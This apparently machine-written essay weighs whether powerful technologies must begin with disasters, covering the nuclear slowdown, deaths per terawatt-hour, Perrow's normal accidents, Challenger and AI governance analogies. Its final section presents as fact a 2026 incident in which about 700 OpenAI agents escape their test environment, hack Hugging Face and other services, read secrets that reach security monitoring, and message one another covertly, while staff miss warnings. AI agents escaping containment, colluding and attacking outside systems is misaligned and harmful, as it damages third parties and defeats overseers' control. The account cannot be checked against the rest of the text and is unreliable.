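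High interest rates made construction delays much more expensive. Rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, and a reactor earns nothing until it is finished. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a six-year project grows to a debt of $1.77 by the time the plant opens. If the project takes twelve years, the debt is $3.14. When a rule delays construction, it is therefore hard to say how much of the extra cost comes from the rule and how much from the interest.

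Utilities gave the Energy Information Administration their reasons for the 100 cancellations, often several for the same reactor. They cited lower demand forecasts for about half, trouble raising money for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 37, and cheaper power from other sources for 18. They never gave regulation as the only reason, although they had a strong incentive to blame the government rather than their own bad forecasts. The agency agreed that regulation alone did not justify a cancellation, but added that rules could lengthen construction and raise its cost until a plant was no longer worth finishing.

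After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. It also ordered changes to plants already under construction. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, some of those plants took 13 to 17 years to finish, and costs approached $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules delayed some of these plants and made them more expensive, though they think other causes mattered more in total.

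Poberejsky and Gex think the accident mattered much more. They note that utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. This difference is real, but utilities had first cancelled plants that were only planned. By 1980, the Energy Information Administration observed, they had none of those left, so any project they cancelled after that had to be further along.

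The two economists also use synthetic control, which combines data from other countries into an imaginary United States that matches the real one before 1979, then compares the two afterwards. They conclude that without the accident the country could have had 200 more reactors today. But they date the slowdown from 1979, although orders had already collapsed in 1975. Plants take years to build, so the number of working reactors kept rising long after utilities had stopped ordering them, which makes the accident look like the turning point.

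Nobody can tell whether orders would have recovered in the 1980s without the accident, but a quick recovery seems unlikely given so much spare capacity and such high interest rates.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Costs had also been rising before 1979. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors. Their costs had been falling rapidly, but in the late 1960s and 1970s they began to rise rapidly.

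*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors, because earlier research had covered mainly the United States and France. It found much milder cost increases in many other countries, and some decreases. A co-author, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, takes this to mean that the dramatic rise was an American problem that followed Three Mile Island. But the paper also reports a steep rise in American costs before the accident. A passage quoted in *AHC*, a thread on an alternate-history forum, covers 48 American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Their cost more than doubled, from between $600 and $900 per kilowatt to about $1,800 to $2,500.

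Lovering and colleagues measured "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, as if a plant were built in one night. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that interest is one of the largest costs of a slow project. They also accuse Lovering and colleagues of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest matters for the total bill, but less for whether builders abroad found ways to keep labour and materials cheap.

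Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT examined 50 years of American nuclear construction data (summarised in MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*). They found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although engineers normally expect repetition to lower costs. Safety rules explained some but not all of the increase. Indirect costs such as engineering, planning and supervision accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987.

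Engineers and supervisors surely spend some of those extra hours on paperwork and redesign because the rules keep changing. But builders also caused some of their own problems, and redesigning a half-built plant is expensive whether or not regulators require it. Koomey and Hultman say that many companies started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete, and moved on to larger reactors before they had learned from smaller ones.

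### Politics after Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that fossil-fuel interests used Chernobyl to campaign against nuclear power, as Edison had used the deaths in New York to campaign against a competitor. They compared the votes of members of the US Congress on nuclear bills with the donations those members received. Members who received more fossil-fuel money cast fewer pro-nuclear votes after the accident but not before it, and the change was largest in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also printed more articles critical of nuclear power.

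After Chernobyl, British members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than their colleagues. The average for all members was 0.02. The sponsored members did not talk more about health in general, which suggests that they were defending coal.

There is fairly good evidence that competitors exploited the accident, but weaker evidence that this stopped reactors from being built. American utilities had placed no orders since 1978, so nothing Congress did after 1986 can explain why the orders stopped. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the disaster as one of several causes. The accident may have made a larger difference in other countries that were still building reactors.

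### Deaths per terawatt-hour

To estimate the harm from lower nuclear output, researchers first compare the dangers of different fuels, usually by counting the deaths each causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. The count covers accidents and air pollution at every stage, from mining to waste disposal, so it includes coal miners and people who breathe smoke as well as power-station workers.

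Kharecha and Hansen use European estimates of 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.821 for natural gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. Consider a plant with a capacity of one gigawatt that runs at full power for 90% of the year. It produces

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7,884 gigawatt-hours, or about 7.9 terawatt-hours

Multiplying by the death rates gives the expected deaths each year:

| Fuel | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year |
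|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 226 |
| Natural gas | 2.821 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | 0.6 |

The coal figure is very uncertain. Its range is 7.15 to 114, which would mean 56 to 900 deaths a year from this one plant. The estimated rate for coal power in China, where plants are dirtier, is 77.

Even a more pessimistic view of Chernobyl leaves nuclear power with a lower death rate than coal or gas. Kharecha and Hansen calculate that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths between 1971 and 2009, and their death rate implies that reactors produced about 66,000 terawatt-hours over that period. Adding all 16,000 deaths that the WHO's cancer agency projected for Chernobyl, even though the 4,900 already includes some deaths from fallout, raises the nuclear rate to about 0.32 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is roughly 90 times lower than the central estimate for coal and nine times lower than the one for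 gas. To match coal's rate, nuclear power would have had to kill about 1.9 million people.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany offers the clearest test of the effects of giving up nuclear power. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, the government cancelled plans to let its reactors run longer. It soon closed almost half of them for good and promised to close the rest by 2022. UNSCEAR did not publish its first report on the accident until 2013.

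*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses power plants' operating records to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost at about $12 billion. More than 70% of that came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The earlier figures imply that the economists valued each death at about $7.6 million or more. A different value would change the total cost but not the number of deaths.

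The phase-out also removed the risk of a German accident. Suppose a severe accident would cost €400 billion, an invented figure. For removing that risk to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the phase-out would have to prevent one such accident every 50 to 133 years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the likelihood or the cost of an accident to think the policy worthwhile.

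After the accident, Japan stopped its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared electricity use and deaths before and after prices rose. People used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather than would have if prices had not risen, presumably because they heated their homes less.

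In their Cato brief, the three economists extend this result to the whole country and conclude that higher prices probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident did. They count the 1,232 evacuation deaths as part of the accident. But these deaths also came from the official response, and counting them there would reduce the accident's toll to the 130 projected radiation deaths and make the response look even worse. The economists featured the comparison with the accident in the abstract of the paper's first version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), but left it out of the published abstract.

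The Japanese government could have avoided some of the harm even with the reactors off, for example by helping poorer households pay for heating. Stopping reactors to check them after a meltdown is much easier to defend than leaving them off for years, because more people die each winter they stay off.

### Estimates for the whole world

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without nuclear power, fossil fuels would have produced the same electricity. They substituted a coal plant for each reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity over time and a gas plant for each of the others, so coal replaced about 95% of the nuclear electricity.

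Almost the whole result depends on that choice. If gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the same death rates would give only about 180,000 prevented deaths. Kharecha and Hansen defend their choice of coal by arguing that companies built most existing reactors before 1990, when gas plants suited to running all day were not yet available. This argument is good for the 1970s and 1980s but weaker for later years. After Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper, Kharecha and Hansen denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had presumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

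Their figure of 1.84 million measures the benefit of the reactors that people built, although it is sometimes used to measure the harm of the slowdown. That harm depends on how many more reactors people would have built and what those reactors would have replaced. Finishing a cancelled reactor whose electricity nobody needed would not automatically have closed a coal plant, but the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled reactors could have paid for themselves by replacing oil and gas.

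Makarin and colleagues try to estimate the number of missing reactors. They studied 34 countries that had built nuclear plants and found that, after Chernobyl, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year than before. Over 38 years, this comes to

0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

To estimate the effect on health, they used satellite measurements of air pollution in cities near nuclear plants. Pollution fell after a plant opened. From the size of the fall, they calculated that each additional plant would save 816,058 years of life. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss of about 318 million years of life.

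They say this estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and there are good reasons not to. It assumes that building would have continued at its earlier pace for nearly four decades, regardless of demand and costs. It also seems to mix two units. The 389 are individual reactors, but the pollution study counts each power station as one plant, and many stations have several reactors. If the typical station had two, the estimated loss would be about half as large.

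The American part of the estimate is also doubtful. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, and Poberejsky and Gex attribute 200 to Three Mile Island, but the country has never had many more than 110 reactors operating. Both papers are probably describing much the same gap, and a large part of it stems from a collapse in orders that preceded both accidents. The same doubt applies to the 2.3 million premature deaths that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to Three Mile Island, especially because they assume that reactors would also have become about three times as powerful.

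### What the death rates leave out

An average over past decades can miss rare accidents. This one includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but no worse accident near a large city, because none has happened. Later evidence about very large accidents could raise the nuclear rate, but only an enormous increase would bring it up to coal's.

Deaths are also only part of the harm. Chernobyl left 3,110 square kilometres too contaminated to live in. Makarin and colleagues report that the response took more than 500,000 workers and about $68 billion, and that Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. Deaths per terawatt-hour exclude families who lose their homes and towns, but they also exclude people who survive with lung or heart disease from coal smoke. Kharecha and Hansen cite estimates of about ten serious illnesses for every death from fossil fuels and about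 three for every death from nuclear power. The death rates also leave out climate change, which makes coal look safer than it is.

The risk of nuclear weapons is harder to include. The technology that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and used fuel contains plutonium. Kharecha and Hansen left this risk out because they saw no meaningful way to quantify it. If civilian nuclear power made nuclear war even slightly more likely, the expected deaths could be large. This is a much stronger objection to spreading the technology to new countries than to keeping German reactors open.

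Radioactive waste has killed very few people so far, but some of it stays dangerous for thousands of years, and an annual death rate reflects little of that long-term risk. Concern about waste also slowed nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1976, California banned new nuclear sites until the waste problem had a solution, which contributed to the cancellation of two reactors in 1978.

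Caution also made nuclear power somewhat safer. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to warn one another about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. American reactors ran at about 60% of their capacity until 1985 but reached 90% by 2000, so each produced about 50% more electricity. Better training and maintenance after Three Mile Island may have helped, although the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s also made plants more efficient. Makarin and colleagues could not put a value on the meltdowns that building fewer reactors may have prevented.

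The slowdown also made some reactors more dangerous. Because democracies built few new plants, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues find that older reactors have more accidents. Designers calculate that the newest types would suffer serious core damage between 3 and 60 times in 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 times for the older types. Some of that improvement came from studying accidents, so rules that demanded better designs did good, but other rules and costs did harm by preventing anyone from building those designs.

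### When caution did harm

The German phase-out is good evidence that a society can overreact to an accident. The reactors were already built and paid for, and coal was the main replacement. The government could have known this in 2011. It acted on a real danger but gave too little weight to the danger of coal, perhaps because nobody can identify the particular people coal smoke kills.

The American case proves much less. Many of the cancelled reactors were a mistake from the beginning, because utilities had ordered them to meet demand that never came. Koomey and Hultman think some tightening of the rules was justified after Three Mile Island, where operators' errors led to half the core melting. Even people who find the rules excessive would probably have wanted better operator training after that. Having to change half-finished plants harmed builders most. Regulators can require the same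 level of safety at a much lower cost if they settle their requirements before construction starts.

Nuclear power may also have grown too quickly at the start. If utilities had waited for complete designs and a few years of experience with each size of reactor, they might have built fewer plants in the early 1970s and more in the 1980s. Nobody has tested this properly, and slower building would have meant burning more coal in the meantime. Still, there is no contradiction in regretting the closure of Germany's reactors and thinking that America should have started more slowly.

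## Do powerful technologies always begin with disasters?

Powerful technologies do not always begin with disasters, though defenders of fast development treat electricity and nuclear power as examples of a general rule that they do. The internet changed most of the economy, and its best-known early accident, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, disrupted several thousand computers and killed nobody.

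A defender could reply that the rule is about technologies that handle a lot of energy or poison, such as the high-pressure steam boilers that often burst in the early nineteenth century. That is closer to the truth, but it means little more than that technologies able to kill people usually kill some. It leaves open how many people they kill and whether anyone could have prevented the deaths. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is the best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable.

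### Perrow's normal accidents

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his own theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Equipment fails, operators make mistakes, and designs have flaws. Engineers therefore add alarms and backups, which work well against the failures they thought of. The trouble starts when two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated.

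Such combinations are likely in systems with what Perrow calls complex interactions. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault can affect equipment that seems unrelated to it. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of parts and about 41 billion sets of four. Engineers can ignore nearly all of these in a simple system, where distant parts do not affect each other, but in a complex one they don't know which sets they can ignore and cannot test them all.

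Perrow's other condition is tight coupling, meaning the system has little slack. Its steps must follow one another quickly in a fixed order, and operators have few substitutes for a part that fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it breaks, operators understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A normal accident needs both conditions, because complexity confuses the operators and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what went wrong.

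At Three Mile Island, four things failed. Three had failed before, and operators could easily have dealt with any of the four separately. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse. About two hours later someone new arrived and realised what was wrong, which probably saved the rest of the core.

By "normal" Perrow means inevitable, not frequent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and that 400 reactors run for 40 years, or 16,000 reactor-years in total:

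P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^16,000 ≈ 0.80

If many operators each run a small risk, most would never see an accident, but the industry would probably have one. The chance of at least one accident approaches certainty for any constant risk above zero, provided people run the system for long enough. Calling an accident "inevitable" therefore doesn't tell anyone whether to expect it next year or in ten thousand years.

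Perrow's work also gives little support to people who argue against slowing a technology. He thinks very few accidents are normal in his sense. He considers the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, "clearly avoidable" because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. Other writers apply his term more freely. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, say that Chernobyl unfolded very much as he had outlined.

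If an inevitable accident could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow would have society abandon the system, cut it back sharply or redesign it. He also offers some support for the idea that a technology's early years are the worst. He writes that many systems started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of those later became simpler or more loosely coupled. The jet engine, for example, is less complex than the piston engine.

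Whether an accident becomes a disaster also depends on luck. The Bhopal leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow cites an American government calculation that the United States had 17 releases with the same potential in 20 years. None of them coincided with the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly, such as wind blowing toward a crowd of people nearby who had no warning. An industry with no early disasters may therefore simply have been lucky.

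### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organisations had far fewer accidents than they expected, and called them high-reliability organisations. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how the researchers chose their first cases: American air traffic control, a Californian utility's electricity operations, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

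*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers. Jets land on a short, moving runway close to fuel and bombs, and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. Cables catch each jet as it lands, and sailors must set four separate engines to suit its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may be listening in to check the settings. Jets had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, without a recorded error that cost an aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior, and nobody will punish him if he is wrong.

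This is strong evidence about a frequently repeated task. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never failed in n independent tries, its true failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n. For the Enterprise, that is about three in a million. For an organisation that has gone 20 years without a catastrophe, it is 3/20, or a risk of up to about 15% a year. An excellent record at routine work therefore cannot rule out the rare combinations that worried Perrow.

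The Berkeley group also picked its organisations because they were already doing well. Bourrier explains that the group never meant to draw a large sample and test which organisations qualified. The carriers show that people can run a dangerous system very reliably, but not how often others who copy their habits would succeed. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the units in the original research were not necessarily typical even of their own organisations.

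Perrow's evidence is lopsided in the other direction. He and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, relied on documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong. Such documents help trace how failures combined, but they leave out the ordinary days when similar failures did no harm. Perrow suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied.

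*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that the two camps never settled their argument because a plane crash seems to prove Perrow right, while a falling number of crashes seems to prove his critics right. The paper also finds that Perrow's classification predicts accidents badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, but commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put mining in a safer group, though it has killed a great many people. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he may have partly inferred an industry's complexity from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

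Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the Berkeley group for treating air traffic control as tightly coupled. Engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake before two planes collide. They conclude that accidents are not inherently normal in any industry, because the risk depends on each system's design.

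This seems right. Designers can often make a system looser, but they usually have to give up some efficiency. For example, keeping planes five miles apart limits how many can use the same airspace. So when someone calls an accident unavoidable, they may only mean that avoiding it would have made the system slower or more expensive.

AI developers have the same choice. When Bianchi and colleagues applied Perrow's conditions to AI, they judged the models highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. That judgment is out of date, since companies now connect models to one another and to software that acts on their output. Their remedy still makes sense, though. They suggest that a language model in a self-driving car should ask the user to confirm an operation before the car carries it out.

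The most reliable organisations did not start out that way. The US Navy had to learn to handle jets at sea, because it had nowhere else to practise, and Rochlin and colleagues call its written guidelines "the book of historical errors". Even these researchers, who are among the most optimistic about reliability, expect early deaths. In 1987 the Soviet navy was fitting out a large carrier and had never operated one, and they expected it to lose some lives while it learned, unless it was remarkably lucky. They also saw how haste adds to the danger. One carrier cut its preparation by two weeks to save money and had to finish training during a difficult exercise, which visibly raised the risks to its crew and equipment.

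### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every accident would make people less safe. *Trial Without Error* (1979), his letter to American Scientist just after Three Mile Island, argued that nobody could do anything new if every trial needed a guarantee against error. The steam engine, he said, would never have passed such a test. He added that fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors go uncorrected, whereas later users get a safer machine when earlier users have had trouble with theirs.

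In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which Short (1990) reviewed at length in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky compares two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means preventing dangers before they occur, usually through central regulation. Resilience means coping with them afterwards and learning from them, usually through many small trials. He prefers resilience unless people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he expects prevention to waste money that could have protected people in other ways, or to do harm itself.

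He argues partly that the same things bring both safety and harm. A regulator who blocks a new medicine prevents its side effects, but the patients it would have cured stay ill. An AEI article argues that this idea should be central to debates about AI safety. The idea is a good reason to count the harm of doing without a technology.

However, Wildavsky's argument depends heavily on the size of the trials. He writes that people must "sample the unknown in small doses". In *Searching for Safety*, he also agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In his 1979 letter, he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, so that the country would have other sources if one failed. He was arguing against a demand for no errors at all, which is much stricter than what most people who want to slow AI ask for.

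Wildavsky reasons that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, so the safety that new things bring must outweigh their dangers. Short objects that scientists often discover hazards that were already there, and that people live longer partly because governments monitored public health. Such monitoring is a form of anticipation, so the general rise in safety cannot count as evidence for trial and error alone. The Berkeley group also did not accept trial and error as the best way to manage risk, because it was studying organisations in which a single error might destroy a whole industry.

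### The technologies people leave out

Wildavsky chose examples that suited his case, as people usually do when they argue from history. Technologies that survived their accidents come to mind most easily because people still use them.

Suppose that twenty technologies had early disasters, and that ten went on to make the world richer while people gave up the other ten. Someone looking for examples of a powerful technology will probably pick from the successful ten. All of those succeeded despite their accidents, so early disasters will always seem worth enduring, although in this example they were worth it only half the time. This is selection bias, a distortion that comes from how someone picks the cases.

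Disasters also look more unavoidable than they are because few people remember the ones someone prevented. Technologies that began safely therefore rarely come up in discussions of early accidents. And no list of past technologies can include one whose accident wiped out humanity.

Four less familiar cases turned out very differently:

| Technology | Harm | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen airships | 48 deaths on the British R101 in 1930 and 36 in the Hindenburg fire in 1937 | Britain ended its airship programme after the R101, and passenger flights with hydrogen stopped after the Hindenburg | Aeroplanes took over long-distance air travel |
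| Thalidomide, a sedative | About 10,000 children born with malformed limbs or other defects, mostly outside the United States | An American regulator kept asking for more evidence and did not approve it | The official American count was 17 affected children |
| Leaded petrol | Workers died making the lead additive in 1924, and exhaust fumes later exposed whole populations to lead | The American maker suspended sales in 1925 but resumed them a year later | Most countries kept it for decades, and the last stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
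| Recombinant DNA | No known disaster from the early experiments | Scientists halted some experiments in 1974 and agreed on containment rules in 1975 | Patients could get insulin from engineered bacteria by the early 1980s |

People gave up hydrogen airships and lost fairly little, because aeroplanes were improving quickly. Aeroplanes also killed many people in their early years, so switching to them was hardly cautious. The switch shows that the harm from abandoning a technology depends on what replaces it. When Germany gave up its reactors, for example, it burned more coal in their place.

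Thalidomide is harder to interpret. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received the application to sell it. She thought the evidence of safety was weak, and reports of nerve damage in adults worried her. She later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, but she did not predict that it would cause birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that link while the application waited. Kelsey's delay spared thousands of American families, but the crucial knowledge came from countries that had allowed the drug to be sold.

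Wildavsky could fairly say that the Americans were learning from someone else's errors, but the error did not have to be so large. After the drug was withdrawn, scientists produced similar defects by giving it to pregnant rabbits. If the manufacturer had done such tests first, it might have learned the same thing through trial and error on animals, without harming any children.

Leaded petrol complicates the case both for and against slowing a technology after early accidents. Sales were paused after workers who handled the concentrated additive died in 1924, but the deaths drew attention to the danger of handling the concentrate rather than to the small amounts that drivers and pedestrians breathed in over many years. A government committee examined about 250 people, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research, which the government did not fund. Sales resumed before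 anyone had established whether long exposure to small amounts was harmful, and researchers took decades to measure the damage to children's brains.

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated danger. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the experiments came to seem much safer than feared.

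Nobody can show that these precautions prevented a disaster, since there may have been none to prevent. But the halt lasted only months for most of the work, and it did not stop the technology. It was also fairly easy to organise, because few laboratories could do the experiments and companies had little money at stake. Perrow's chart puts DNA research among the complex, tightly coupled systems, alongside nuclear plants, so his categories were again a poor guide to what happened.

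These cases show that powerful technologies do not always begin with disasters, but they can't be used to estimate how often early disasters occur, because they were chosen for their differences. To estimate that, a historian would have to select technologies by a rule set in advance, such as including every technology that reached a tenth of American households within a given period, and then look up how many people each one harmed and what became of it.

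### The warnings before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and cold weather made the rubber stiff. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the objection.

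Each joint had a second ring in case the first one failed. Leveson and colleagues say that this backup made the decision-makers overconfident. If each ring had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But the same cold affected both rings, and the failure of the first helped to cause the failure of the second. If the second ring failed half the time when the first one did, both would fail once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often:

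0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

These numbers are invented, but Perrow makes the same point about safety devices in general. Backups can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Selection bias also contributed to the decision to launch on a near-freezing morning. Managers compared the launch temperatures of only the earlier flights that had come back with damaged rings. Some of those flights had launched on cold days and some on warm ones, so temperature did not seem to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joints at about 17°C or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

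Perrow complains that accident investigators make a similar mistake. If they find two faults at a plant after an explosion, they blame those faults, but nobody checks the plants that had both faults and did not explode.

NASA had seen damaged rings on several flights that landed safely, and it gradually came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" and, as Bourrier recounts, traced it partly to constant pressure on the shuttle's budget. This is a serious problem for Wildavsky's argument because people learned the wrong lesson from small errors. Each safe landing made the damage seem tolerable, even though worse damage could still destroy the shuttle.

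Hindsight can make almost any accident look like the result of ignored warnings. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards, it had an accident similar to Bhopal's, though much less deadly. The inspectors came back, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined its owner. The space shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA could not have stopped flying every time someone worried about one of them.

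A fairer test of whether an accident was avoidable is whether someone had given a specific warning that was practical to act on. Challenger clearly meets this test, because engineers had warned which part could fail, why, and at what temperatures, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the designers had not imagined the conditions that misled the operators. Perrow thinks preventable failures are "vastly more frequent" than unforeseeable ones, and that they still happen partly because of pressure to keep up production. If he is right, most of the accidents that people call unavoidable could have been avoided, often by waiting.

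### How writers on AI use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies can do enormous good and enormous harm, and that both matter to national power. They also acknowledge differences, such as private companies leading AI development and software being much harder to monitor than uranium.

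But they mean very different things by "nuclear". Some write about the physicists who tried to keep fission research secret before the Second World War, and others about arms treaties or international inspections. A newer group looks at safety rules for nuclear power stations, often alongside those for aviation and medicine. Earlier works tended to focus on the 1940s, while recent ones more often use later treaties and regulators. Hatz suspects AI is changing so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying the last one.

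The works that cite the Baruch Plan draw opposite lessons from it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some works cite it as a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead, while others treat it as evidence that governments will consider radical ideas in a crisis.

Hatz's main finding is that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they are not much alike. A comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what would not work for AI, or make ambitious policies easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of the works she reviewed, but not of the argument from early accidents. Someone who says that AI's accidents will be worth it because electricity's were is making a prediction, which is reliable only to the extent that the two technologies are similar.

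Her method also limits what the review can establish. She included only works that drew recommendations for AI from a nuclear case or theory, so she probably left out people who looked at nuclear history and found nothing useful in it. Several of the researchers she cites are cautious about their own conclusions. They point out that nuclear technology has only one history, and nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened if people had gone more slowly.

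## What changed after the Hugging Face incident of 2026?

During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training, and in September AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In early December, Congress was still considering bills.

The incident is a recent test of how an accident affects the pace of AI development. It is easier to study than the nuclear slowdown in one way, because the companies explained their decisions within weeks. But both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had a motive both to look careful and to avoid falling behind.

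### The damage and the missed warnings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently and found that roughly 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own using software tools. METR also counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although each should have been working alone (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026).

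The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of which gave access to its security monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services. The intrusion was serious but much milder than the electrical and nuclear accidents, because the known damage was to data and security.

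Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. It told the public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed OpenAI's involvement on 21 July.

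OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to notice:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
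| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage | The security team fixed the faults it knew about, and the tests resumed |

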